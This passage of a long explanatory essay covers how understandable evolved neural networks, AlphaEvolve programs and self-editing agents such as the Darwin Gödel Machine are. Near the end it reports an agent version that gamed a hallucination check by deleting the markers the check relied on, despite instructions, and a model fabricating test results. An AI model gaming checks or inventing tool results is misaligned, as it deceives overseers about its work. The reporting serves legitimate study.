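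Because the network's only input is a pixel's position, anyone can draw what an inner unit does by colouring each pixel according to the unit's response there. The units in the evolved skull network produced only 24 distinct patterns. Most were symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different units picked out the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy's units showed a patchwork of blotches and fine ripples, which were not symmetrical in any of the 12 layers before the output.

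### One weight at a time

The team then varied one weight at a time, kept the rest fixed and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight changed the angle of the stem. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also published all the others.

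They call the trained networks *fractured* and *entangled*. A network is fractured if it handles one regularity with several separate pieces. The trained butterfly's wings match, but the network encodes them separately, so changing one does not change the other. A network is entangled if the same piece affects things that should vary separately. In the trained apple, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. According to the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*, conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults.

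The two skull networks are equally predictable, since anyone can run either one on all 65,536 pixels and list the results. They differ in how well people can explain and change them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can be equivalent in everything people observe and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them. Checking the finished pictures, however thoroughly, would not have revealed which network had a weight for the mouth.

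Kumar's team also checked whether the trained copy might be just as orderly in a way that examining single units would miss. A feature such as the mouth might, for example, be spread over a fixed mixture of units. The team used a standard statistical method to find the mixtures that accounted for most of the variation in each layer. The resulting patterns were slightly tidier but nowhere near as orderly as the evolved ones. The team also changed several weights together in random directions, which still produced meaningful variations on the picture in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one. These results make the simplest kind of hidden order unlikely, though they don't exclude every kind.

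### Was it evolution?

Evolution alone probably isn't the explanation. For *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and a computer doing the scoring. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), it could not rediscover the skull or the butterfly. Kumar and colleagues add that the networks from that experiment had significantly more units and connections than the originals, a possible sign of fracture. Thompson's circuit, which also evolved towards a fixed score, was tangled too. Human biology also seems more entangled than factored, since many traits depend on many genes at once, as a blog post by Emerging Scholars (2025) points out.

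The people who chose the pictures are a more likely explanation. They may have liked symmetry, but they also influenced the networks in a less obvious way. Every new set of 15 pictures showed them what happened when the software altered a network's weights. A picture was likely to have published descendants if its offspring were varied and recognisable, but not if they were all blobs. In effect, visitors were varying the weights over many generations and keeping the networks that responded well. Selection of this kind would very likely produce a weight that opens a mouth.

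The chooser may not have to be human. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. These models tended to return to the same kinds of picture, but one skull they evolved changed smoothly when its network was perturbed and was less fractured than a skull produced by gradient descent. The experiment only partly separates the causes, because the models were still instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, as the prompt reproduced in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) shows.

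Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order in which the skull's features appeared. The images in its lineage became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, then resembled a face, and only later a skull. Each stage could reuse what the earlier ones had established. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the skull and learned the two sides separately. This explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the lineages and did not test it by changing the order. Starting small and adding parts gradually can't be sufficient to explain the difference, since Woolley and Stanley's algorithm did that too.

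The evolved wiring explains some of the difference. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Its units were partly regular, and many were symmetrical. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343. This also made the remaining units more orderly, while three standard ways of cutting a network to the same size did not.

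Do and colleagues compared networks by changing each weight slightly and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. A weight passes if it did, and a network's score is the share of its weights that pass. This is more systematic than looking through examples, but a weight that hardly affects the picture would pass as easily as one that opens the skull's mouth. The score therefore measures how well the picture withstands small changes at least as much as whether the weights control meaningful features.

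The choice of pictures may also have favoured evolution. Kumar's team picked three out of thousands. They reply that Huizinga's earlier study found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder, which addresses the worry that these three were flukes. But all three pictures came from evolved networks, so a compact, orderly way of drawing them was certain to exist. Do and colleagues applied their pruning method to pictures from elsewhere and again found some regular units, though the results were weaker for scenes with busy backgrounds. They had no evolved networks of those pictures for comparison.

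Training a network by gradient descent on a single picture also does little to make it represent the mouth separately from the rest of the face. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on thousands or trillions of skulls would learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they leave that experiment to others.

### Getting orderly units from gradient descent

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found that gradient descent can produce more orderly units if the training asks for them. (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped to propose the hypothesis, also worked on this study.) Alongside the network that draws the butterfly, the team trained a second network to compress the pattern of each unit into two numbers and then reconstruct it. A symmetrical pattern survives this treatment better than a jumble does. The drawing network had to reduce

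picture error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term matters. It started at zero, so that the network could begin learning the butterfly, and rose to 0.1.

Not every run succeeded, but in those that did, many more of the units were symmetrical, though the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate. The result shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce the disorder that Kumar's team saw.

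Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to divide numbers that wrap round to 0 after 96, so that 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. With a common technique that keeps weights small, the network typically needed 98,000 training steps to get 99% of the unseen problems right. With the best version of the new method added, it needed 8,000. Without the technique for keeping weights small, another version of the method succeeded in only one run out of eight.

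The speed-up suggests that orderly units help a network find a general rule. It is weaker evidence that they make the network easier for people to understand, because the team measured how fast the network learned and not whether people could explain or edit it more easily afterwards.

### Retraining part of a picture

People who want to change a real network usually retrain it, as Pomerleau would have had to do after the bridge. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how well the two kinds of network withstand retraining. They retrained each skull network only on the area around the mouth, opening and closing it in small steps 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face gradually decayed and picked up stray colours. The evolved networks also did better on three similar tasks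 with the butterfly and the apple.

Retraining did more than turn the evolved network's mouth weight up and down. Lehman and Stanley found that this weight was not among those that moved most. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased the damage, even though the mouth weight was still there. They also retrained the skull on changes devised by an image-editing program instead of by varying the network's own weights. The evolved network again held up better, though not all the changes they tried worked equally well.

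The advantage disappeared when the new picture had a large X painted across one side of the skull. Both kinds of network then forgot a great deal. A simpler experiment gave the same result without any evolution. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x, which is the same on both sides of zero:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They retrained it using only positive numbers, to make the line less steep. The negative side changed to match, as long as they changed the slope in five or more small steps. Retraining the network on a saw-tooth wave destroyed the match between the sides. So the networks' organisation, whether it came from evolution or a person, protected them only during changes that fit it, and it gives an engineer little help with other changes.

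### Evidence from larger models

All these networks are tiny, and each of the drawing networks produces only one picture. Kumar and colleagues argue that large language models may have the same faults, but much of their evidence comes from the models' answers. They found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 appears to have used two separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 answered both correctly. It may have acquired a single procedure for adding, or it may have learned from more examples without unifying the two procedures. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

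Using answers as evidence here is somewhat awkward, because the skull experiment showed how little outputs reveal about inner structure. If a wrong answer counts as a sign of fracture but a right one doesn't count against it, no test of this kind could refute the hypothesis. Studies of models' internals are stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The network tracked the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, instead of one general rule for flipping pieces.

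Sheppard and colleagues report indirect evidence both that large models are well organised and that they are fractured. Researchers using feature-finding methods have found that language models represent days of the week, colours and counting in simple, regular shapes, as a well-organised network would. But GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when experimenters changed the prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard's team suspects that a model may be orderly on subjects with plenty of training data and fractured on those with little. They have tried their method only on small networks with fixed-length inputs, and say it may need adapting to work on larger networks and more varied data.

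## AlphaEvolve and programs evolved by language models

Genetic programming is the kind of evolutionary search that breeds computer programs. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the results, which seems to avoid the main difficulty with neural networks, but it can still be hard to work out why a program performs well. John Koza, whose software designed the telescope eyepiece, set out the method in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to write the variations, and its programs look much like a human programmer's. In one case, the mathematicians who ran it still needed several days to work out why its program did so well.

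### Trees and dead branches

Koza treated a program as a tree. Each branching point holds an operation, such as + or ×, and each leaf holds an input or a constant. To combine two programs, the computer picks a random point in each tree and swaps everything below those points, a step called *crossover*. If every operation accepts any numbers and returns a number, the resulting programs always run, though they may compute something useless.

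Suppose that someone wants a program that computes x² + x, and one of the candidates is this tree:

```
            +
          /   \
         ×     +
        / \   / \
       x   x x   ×
                / \
               −   +
              /|   |\
             x x   x 3
```

As a formula, the tree is x·x + (x + (x − x)·(x + 3)). Since x − x is always 0, its product with x + 3 is also 0, and the tree computes x·x + x. It gets a perfect score with 13 nodes, although five would be enough. The branch x + 3 is dead, because its value never affects the result.

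Dead branches tend to accumulate, and researchers call the resulting growth *bloat*. If crossover replaces part of the five-node tree, the offspring will usually compute something else and score worse. In the 13-node tree, three nodes lie in the dead branch, so if crossover picks all nodes equally often, about 23% of swaps leave the result unchanged. The longer program is no better than the short one, but more of its offspring match its score. There are also many more long programs than short ones that compute x² + x, so a random search is more likely to find a long one.

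A reader can ignore a dead branch when explaining the current program, but a later swap can make that branch affect the output of the program's offspring. If a swap replaced the second x in x − x with a 1, the new program would compute x² + x + (x − 1)(x + 3), and its answer for x = 2 would change from 6 to 11.

The usual remedy is a penalty on length:

adjusted score = score − c × number of nodes

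Suppose the score is the share of whole numbers from −5 to 5 for which the program gives the right answer. If c is 0.01, the 13-node tree gets 0.87 and the five-node tree gets 0.95, so the shorter tree ranks higher. But if c is 0.3, the five-node tree gets −0.5, while a tree with only the node x gets about −0.2, even though it is right only for x = 0. Somebody has to choose c, and even a good choice rewards programs for being short, which doesn't always make them clear.

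### A language model in place of crossover

Random swaps seldom improve a long program, much as Eurisko's changes to its own code mostly introduced bugs. FunSearch, which DeepMind developed in 2023, gets its variations from a language model instead. It runs many Python programs, keeps those with the best results, shows some of them to a language model and asks for more like them (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*).

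Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a successor of that name, which follows the same basic loop:

1. A person describes the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs and puts it in a prompt, along with a few other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
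5. If the program works and ranks highly enough, AlphaEvolve adds it to the archive. The loop then returns to step 2.

If the archive kept only the highest scorers, it might soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways of keeping the programs varied. One divides them into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. The other, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can stay in the archive even if a longer one scores higher.

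Eurisko's H59 raised its own score by adding its name to lists of discoverers. AlphaEvolve gives its evolved programs no such way to alter their scores, because the evaluator stays fixed throughout the search. But a program can still exploit a flaw in what the evaluator measures.

AlphaEvolve combines a language model, an evolutionary search and a handwritten evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the language model the source of variation and the evaluator the "fitness function". When the search ends, the user can run a single program without the rest of the system, and can read it without understanding the language model's weights. This is the main argument for using readable code to make AI systems easier to understand. It is weaker for agents that evolve their own code, because the finished agent still runs a language model.

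### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs in Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the program targets "stranded" resources, such as processors that are idle because their machine has run out of memory.

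Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, and another has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free. On the first machine, the job would take all the free memory and strand 2 cores, because no other job could use them without memory. On the second machine, it would leave 2 cores and 48 gigabytes for the next job.

Google DeepMind lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as advantages of having the rule as code. The first three correspond roughly to explaining, changing and predicting. If engineers trained a neural network to place the jobs, they could not find out why it had filled up a particular machine just by reading the network.

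These advantages are plausible for a small rule. An engineer can calculate which machine it ranks first for a given job, change it and test the new version. Predicting what thousands of machines will do under the rule is harder, because that also depends on which jobs arrive and on the rest of the scheduler. As with XCON, whose programmers could read every rule, being able to read the code is not enough. Google DeepMind's evidence is the rule's record in use and the company's own estimate of the savings. The announcement does not describe a test of how well engineers could predict or modify the rule. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to product manager Anant Nawalgaria, so more people will face these questions.

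### Programs as hypotheses about players

Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to describe systems they don't understand. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues studied repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier experiment, 411 people had played against 15 bots whose moves followed patterns. The team had four language models play 300-round games against the same bots. For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve then evolved a Python function to predict the player's next move from the moves and results so far.

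The evolved programs predicted the moves of the people and of one language model about as well as a neural network did, and they predicted the other three language models' moves better than the network did. So in this case the team did not have to give up accuracy to get readable code.

AlphaEvolve scored each program on accuracy and on *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how long a person would need to understand the code, based on its operations and the values they act on. Like Koza-style length penalties, this favors simpler programs, but nobody had to choose a value for c. The search produced a range of programs, and no other program beat any of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. The team then took the simplest one whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best. They had to choose that threshold too, but they could do so after seeing how much accuracy the extra complexity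 added.

The selected programs differed mainly in how they tracked the opponent. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move followed each of the others, which takes nine, and the program for GPT 5.1 used 27. If an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order, the three counts come out equal and don't help predict the next move, but the nine counts show that paper always follows rock. These three language models also beat the bots more often than people did, and the team suggests that their more detailed tracking is the reason.

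Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and do not claim that people or language models really choose their moves this way. This caution is sensible, because the two skull networks produced the same picture by very different means. Nearly all the programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same standard learning method. The players may really learn that way, but the model that wrote the programs had been exposed to existing theories of human play during training, and may have kept proposing a method that was common in its training data. The team suggests looking inside the language models for something that corresponds to the tables of counts, which would require interpretability methods. Some of these methods try to extract programs from networks directly.

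### The hypercube program

Ellenberg and colleagues, five mathematicians, used AlphaEvolve on a problem about permutations, the different ways of ordering n things. The permutations form a network in which each permutation is a point, and a line joins two points if swapping two of the things turns one ordering into the other. They wanted to know how large a hypercube this network contains. A hypercube extends the square and the cube to more dimensions, and one with d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners.

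The search looked for pairs of permutations with a high *d-invariant*, not for hypercubes directly. A computer can calculate this number quickly, and it turned out to equal the dimension of the hypercube the team found. The best general construction they knew gave 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

The mathematicians first tried FunSearch, prompting it for short code. A run for n = 11 produced a program of a few lines that scored 17, as good as the known construction, but it scored only 13 for n = 13. Starting from this program, FunSearch soon found one that scored 21 and differed only in starting one list at n/4 instead of n/3, rounded down. The mathematicians then tried other starting points by hand and found that starting at 3 worked best whatever the value of n. They could make this change because they could see which number to try. The program also returned a third permutation,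 which the evaluator ignored.

AlphaEvolve then ran overnight, scoring each program on every n from 10 to 50. The run evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs and cost about $70 at public prices. The table compares the program it found with the construction the team already knew. The mathematicians later proved that the pattern in the last column continues for every power of two.

| n | Known construction | Evolved program |
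|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |

One of the five, Geordie Williamson, describes a program of theirs that "performs well but we didn't understand why" in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), the notes to a public lecture. The program was rather long, and this time the prompt had not asked for short code. It included an optimisation routine that the team believes almost never ran, and it searched through a large class of constructions but always ended up using the same one. Such code is harder to dismiss than x − x because it appears to have a purpose.

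Williamson compares the next step to decompiling, which means turning machine code back into something a person can read. The scores themselves gave a clue. Each time n doubled, the score doubled and then rose by a further n:

score(2n) = 2 × score(n) + n

So a score of 12 for n = 8 leads to 24 + 8 = 32 for n = 16, and then to 64 + 16 = 80 for n = 32. In general, if n = 2ᵐ, the score is m · 2ᵐ⁻¹.

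The mathematicians then inspected the code and found the small part that produced the permutations. For powers of two, it amounted to writing each number in binary and reversing the digits. When n = 8, for example, 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The full permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second permutation comes from reversing the digits and then changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The team had already found this pair for n = 8 but had not noticed the pattern.

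With this description, they proved that the hypercube exists for every power of two and has at least half the largest possible dimension. They could then explain why the program succeeded and predict its score for values of n far beyond those in the search. None of the systems in the earlier sections was understood this well. Besides reading the code, the mathematicians had to set aside the parts that did nothing, recognise the pattern in the rest and prove a theorem about it. A programmer who knew Python but not this branch of mathematics could probably have described only what each line did.

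The program's history also showed how much the result depended on the evaluator. When the team searched the logs, they found earlier programs that had computed the same pair of permutations when n was a power of two. Those programs did badly at other values of n, so their average scores were low, and the final program did not descend from them. AlphaEvolve later found the idea again in a program that handled every n well enough. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that the best possible score never falls as n grows, so the evaluator could have credited a program at each n with its best score up to that point, which would have given the early programs high scores.

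Ellenberg and colleagues do not think their experience is typical. FunSearch had earlier found a *cap set*, a collection of points with no three in a line, that was larger than any previously found in an eight-dimensional grid. The mathematicians have no satisfying explanation for its size, and they accept that there may not be one. In such a case, someone can follow every step a program takes to build its answer and still not know why the answer is good.

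### What 121 runs produced

A good final score can come from a new idea, better constants or a quirk in the evaluator. To tell these apart, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded whole searches for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs that produced 10,672 different programs. The runs used four systems similar to AlphaEvolve (but not AlphaEvolve itself), five language models and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical and ten came from programming contests. They also built EvoReplay, a tool that returns to any point in a run, changes something and tries again.

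Each run lasted 100 steps, but few of these contributed to the final program. Its lineage typically had only six generations in the mathematical tasks and four in the contest tasks. This makes it much easier to trace how a program came about, because there are about half a dozen edits to read instead of a hundred.

The edits were often repetitive. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines restored something that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five steps before. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate of 0.99992 was replaced by one with 0.99988, then restored, removed again and restored again. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines in their main text as exact copies, but explain in an appendix that the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Exact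 copies must therefore make up less than 30% of the added lines.

The final code shows none of this back-and-forth. XCON's maintainers often struggled to tell why a rule had been written, but they could at least assume that someone had had a reason for it. A line in an evolved program may be there only because the last of several reversals left it in. The team suggests showing the language model which code was already deleted earlier in the program's lineage, which might reduce the waste.

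They also had a language model sort the edits into nine types. Changing constants was the most common type but not the most likely to help. The odds of a higher score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library. The last figure is the least certain because it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type for which the model's labels didn't reliably match a person's.

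Next, the team tested whether breakthroughs would recur under the same conditions. They chose 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten times for each. The new programs almost always ran and typically recovered 76% of the original's score, but they were almost never the same as the original. Someone with the prompt can therefore predict roughly how well the next program will do, but not what it will look like, which may matter more to whoever maintains the code.

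High scores did not always carry over to new tests, either. In 30 of the contest runs, the team rescored the programs on tests that the search had not used. By the team's count, nine runs also improved on these hidden tests, nine got worse despite a better visible score, and 12 did not change. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system's lost 1,610. An engineer who read both programs in full before using them might still not have known which one would fail.

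### Structure and constants

Pelleriti and colleagues divide a program p into its structure s and its constants θ:

p = s(θ)

In the FunSearch program for permutations, the structure was a way of joining several lists of numbers, and one of the constants was the 3 in n/3. Changing that 3 to a 4 kept the structure but gave a very different score for n = 13.

This division gives a way to check how much the later part of a search contributed. The team took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed and tuned their constants, typically six per program. They used *Bayesian optimisation*, a method that chooses which values to try next on the basis of the results so far, and allowed it only 24 trials per program. They defined the *tuning gap* as

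best score of the whole search − best score from tuning alone

A large gap means the search found something that tuning this structure did not. If the gap is zero or negative, the later steps may have achieved no more than adjusting a few numbers could.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final results of the runs they came from, and 13 matched or beat those results. In the most extreme case, the search ended with a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

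The comparison suggests that the later steps of those runs were mostly a compute-intensive way to adjust constants. It does not show that evolutionary search was useless, because the search had produced the structures that the team then tuned. The comparison also covers only a few programs, and the team draws its conclusion only for the mathematical tasks. The team recommends publishing the score from tuning alongside the final score, so that readers can see how much came from new structure.

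The structure of evolved code is also easier to understand than its constants. A programmer can describe a structure in words, such as "try random changes, accept fewer bad ones over time, and start again when nothing improves." There may be no such description of why a cooling rate of 0.99992 works better than 0.99988. As with a network's weight, people can see the number easily but can find out what it does only by changing it and rerunning the program. This is manageable with six constants, but in the mathematical runs, the best program's length typically grew by a third over the 100 steps, while its count of numerical constants grew by 70%.

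## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that edit their own code

In 2025, researchers in Canada and at Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code. It uses a search similar to AlphaEvolve's, which improves other programs but not AlphaEvolve itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile.

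### Proof before every rewrite

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with axioms, which are statements it treats as true. A later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), says the axioms describe the hardware, the machine's original software, anything known about its environment, and a goal, such as earning as much reward as possible. Part of the software, the *proof searcher*, works through pairs of proofs and new programs. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the new program will serve the goal better, the machine switches.

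The proof must show both that the rewrite brings an immediate gain and that the machine would do no better by continuing to look for a different one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, add that the proof must account for every change the machine might later make to itself. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, and could even delete its proof searcher if it first proved that this was worthwhile. Yampolskiy asked whether the verifier must stay fixed. In this design it can change, but the old verifier has to approve the new one.

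None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because a Gödel machine needs a proof only for the rewrites it makes. If it can't prove that a rewrite would help, it leaves its code unchanged, even if the rewrite would have helped.

A Gödel machine might never change its code, and nobody has built a complete one. For an agent that runs on a language model, the obstacle is proving that a change would help. Suppose someone wants to give a coding agent a tool for running tests. A tool designed for one kind of project may confuse the agent when it works on another, depending on how the language model was trained. A proof would need axioms that describe how the model responds to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them.

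A working Gödel machine might also be hard to understand. The proof would show that the new code served the stated goal better, if the axioms were true, but the code could still be as tangled as Thompson's circuit. If people had chosen the goal badly, the machine would pursue it more effectively.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system changes an agent, tries the new version on programming tasks and records its score. It starts with a simple agent built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then has five steps:

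1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent failing at a task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own scaffold, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
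5. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In the main experiment, only about half of the children could still edit code. The system discarded the rest.

The choice of parent is partly random. Each agent's chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the other favours agents that the system has rarely used. For example, an agent that solved half of its tasks and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solved only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

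This keeps poor versions available, and some of them prove useful. The best agent in the main experiment descended from two versions that did worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The agents can edit their prompts, their tools and the order in which they do things. They can't edit the weights of the language model, the benchmark, the diagnosing step, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang's team fixed the archive and the choice of parents to save computation, but an agent could in principle edit these too, since they are also code. Eurisko is a discouraging precedent, because every significant change it made to its own selection procedure introduced a bug.

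The fixed benchmark is also the main advance over Eurisko. Ren and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko relied heavily on Lenat to weed out its bad rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this weeding mainly by benchmark score.

### What the edits achieved

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. It ran for 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On a selection of at most 200 tasks, the best agent solved 50.0% of those it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

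In a separate experiment, the team used Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in several programming languages. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that scored 30.7% had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks the search used to select it, so a score from the search can considerably overstate the selected agent's performance.

The team removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50 tasks.

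| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always edits its best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. This suggests that most of the gain came from improving the scaffold, which an outside editor could also have done, and a smaller part came from letting improved agents do the editing. The exact split is uncertain because SWE-bench experiments were so expensive that the comparison rests on very few runs. On Polyglot, where repeats were cheap, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

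Individual edits are often easy to explain. The starting agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. Version 24 got a new tool that finds a piece of text and replaces it, but makes no change if the text is missing or occurs more than once. The edit came with its own tests. Programmers can easily see why this would help, and many later versions built on it.

The effect of an edit is much harder to predict. Several agents tried to add more precise editing, and their scores differed greatly depending on how they had written it. The effect also depends on the language model. The team took the best scaffold from each experiment and ran it with models that the search had not used to score it:

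| Benchmark | Language model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the improvements are general. That is reasonable for SWE-bench, but the gains on Polyglot are little more than a point and could easily be noise. An engineer who had read all the code in both scaffolds could not have predicted that one would add 40 points with a new model and the other only one point, because a coding agent, unlike AlphaEvolve's finished programs, still calls its language model at every step.

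### The version that removed the markers

The team also used the system to correct a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each had verified, although it had not run any tests.

To detect this, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no tool calls, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average, so the maximum was 2. The team told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for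 them.

After 150 rounds, version 114 had a perfect score of 2.0, and its lineage contained only two edits. Version 96 came next with 1.67. But version 114 had not solved the problem. The difference between its code and its parent's shows how it got its score:

| Event | Parent's log | Version 114's log |
|---|---|---|
| A tool runs | Three entries with markers, for the tool's name, input and result | One entry without markers, containing the same three facts |
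| The model responds to the result | An entry with a marker | An entry without a marker |

The check looked for markers, and version 114 no longer wrote any, so the check would find nothing wrong even if the model was still inventing results. This is objective hacking, as anyone who knows how the check worked can see from the code. Someone who didn't know might well have approved the edit, because a comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. The log also still recorded every real tool call.

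The edit may even have been routine tidying, because the model could not see the checking code when it made the change. It did, however, ignore an explicit instruction. The search would have favoured the edit whatever the reason for it, since it produced a high score. The team found that objective hacking was more common when the agents could see the checking code, so hiding the code was worthwhile.

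Version 96 made more genuine progress. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool calls, so that invented ones were easier to spot. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result from the model's text when no tool had run. This also changed what the check would find in the log, but it removed false claims, whereas version 114 removed the markers that could have exposed them. Version 114 still scored higher, and people had to read the code to see that version 96 was better. Even for version 96, three tasks are little evidence that the remedy works in general.

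Zhang's team had kept the check out of the agents' reach, as Lenat did with some of Eurisko's code after one of its rules credited itself. But the check relied on a log that the agents' own code produced. Protecting an evaluator also requires protecting its sources of evidence, so the markers would have had to come from code that the agents could not edit.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the link between coding and self-improvement, since an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own program. Most other work lacks this link. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, would probably be no better at improving its code. The diagnosing step was also designed for coding, and no agent could change it.

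Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program with a task part that does the work and an editing part that changes the program. Because the editing part belongs to the same program, it can also change itself. The first version of the editing part was deliberately simple, and its instruction amounted to "modify any part of the codebase". The rest of the system, including the archive, works much as before.

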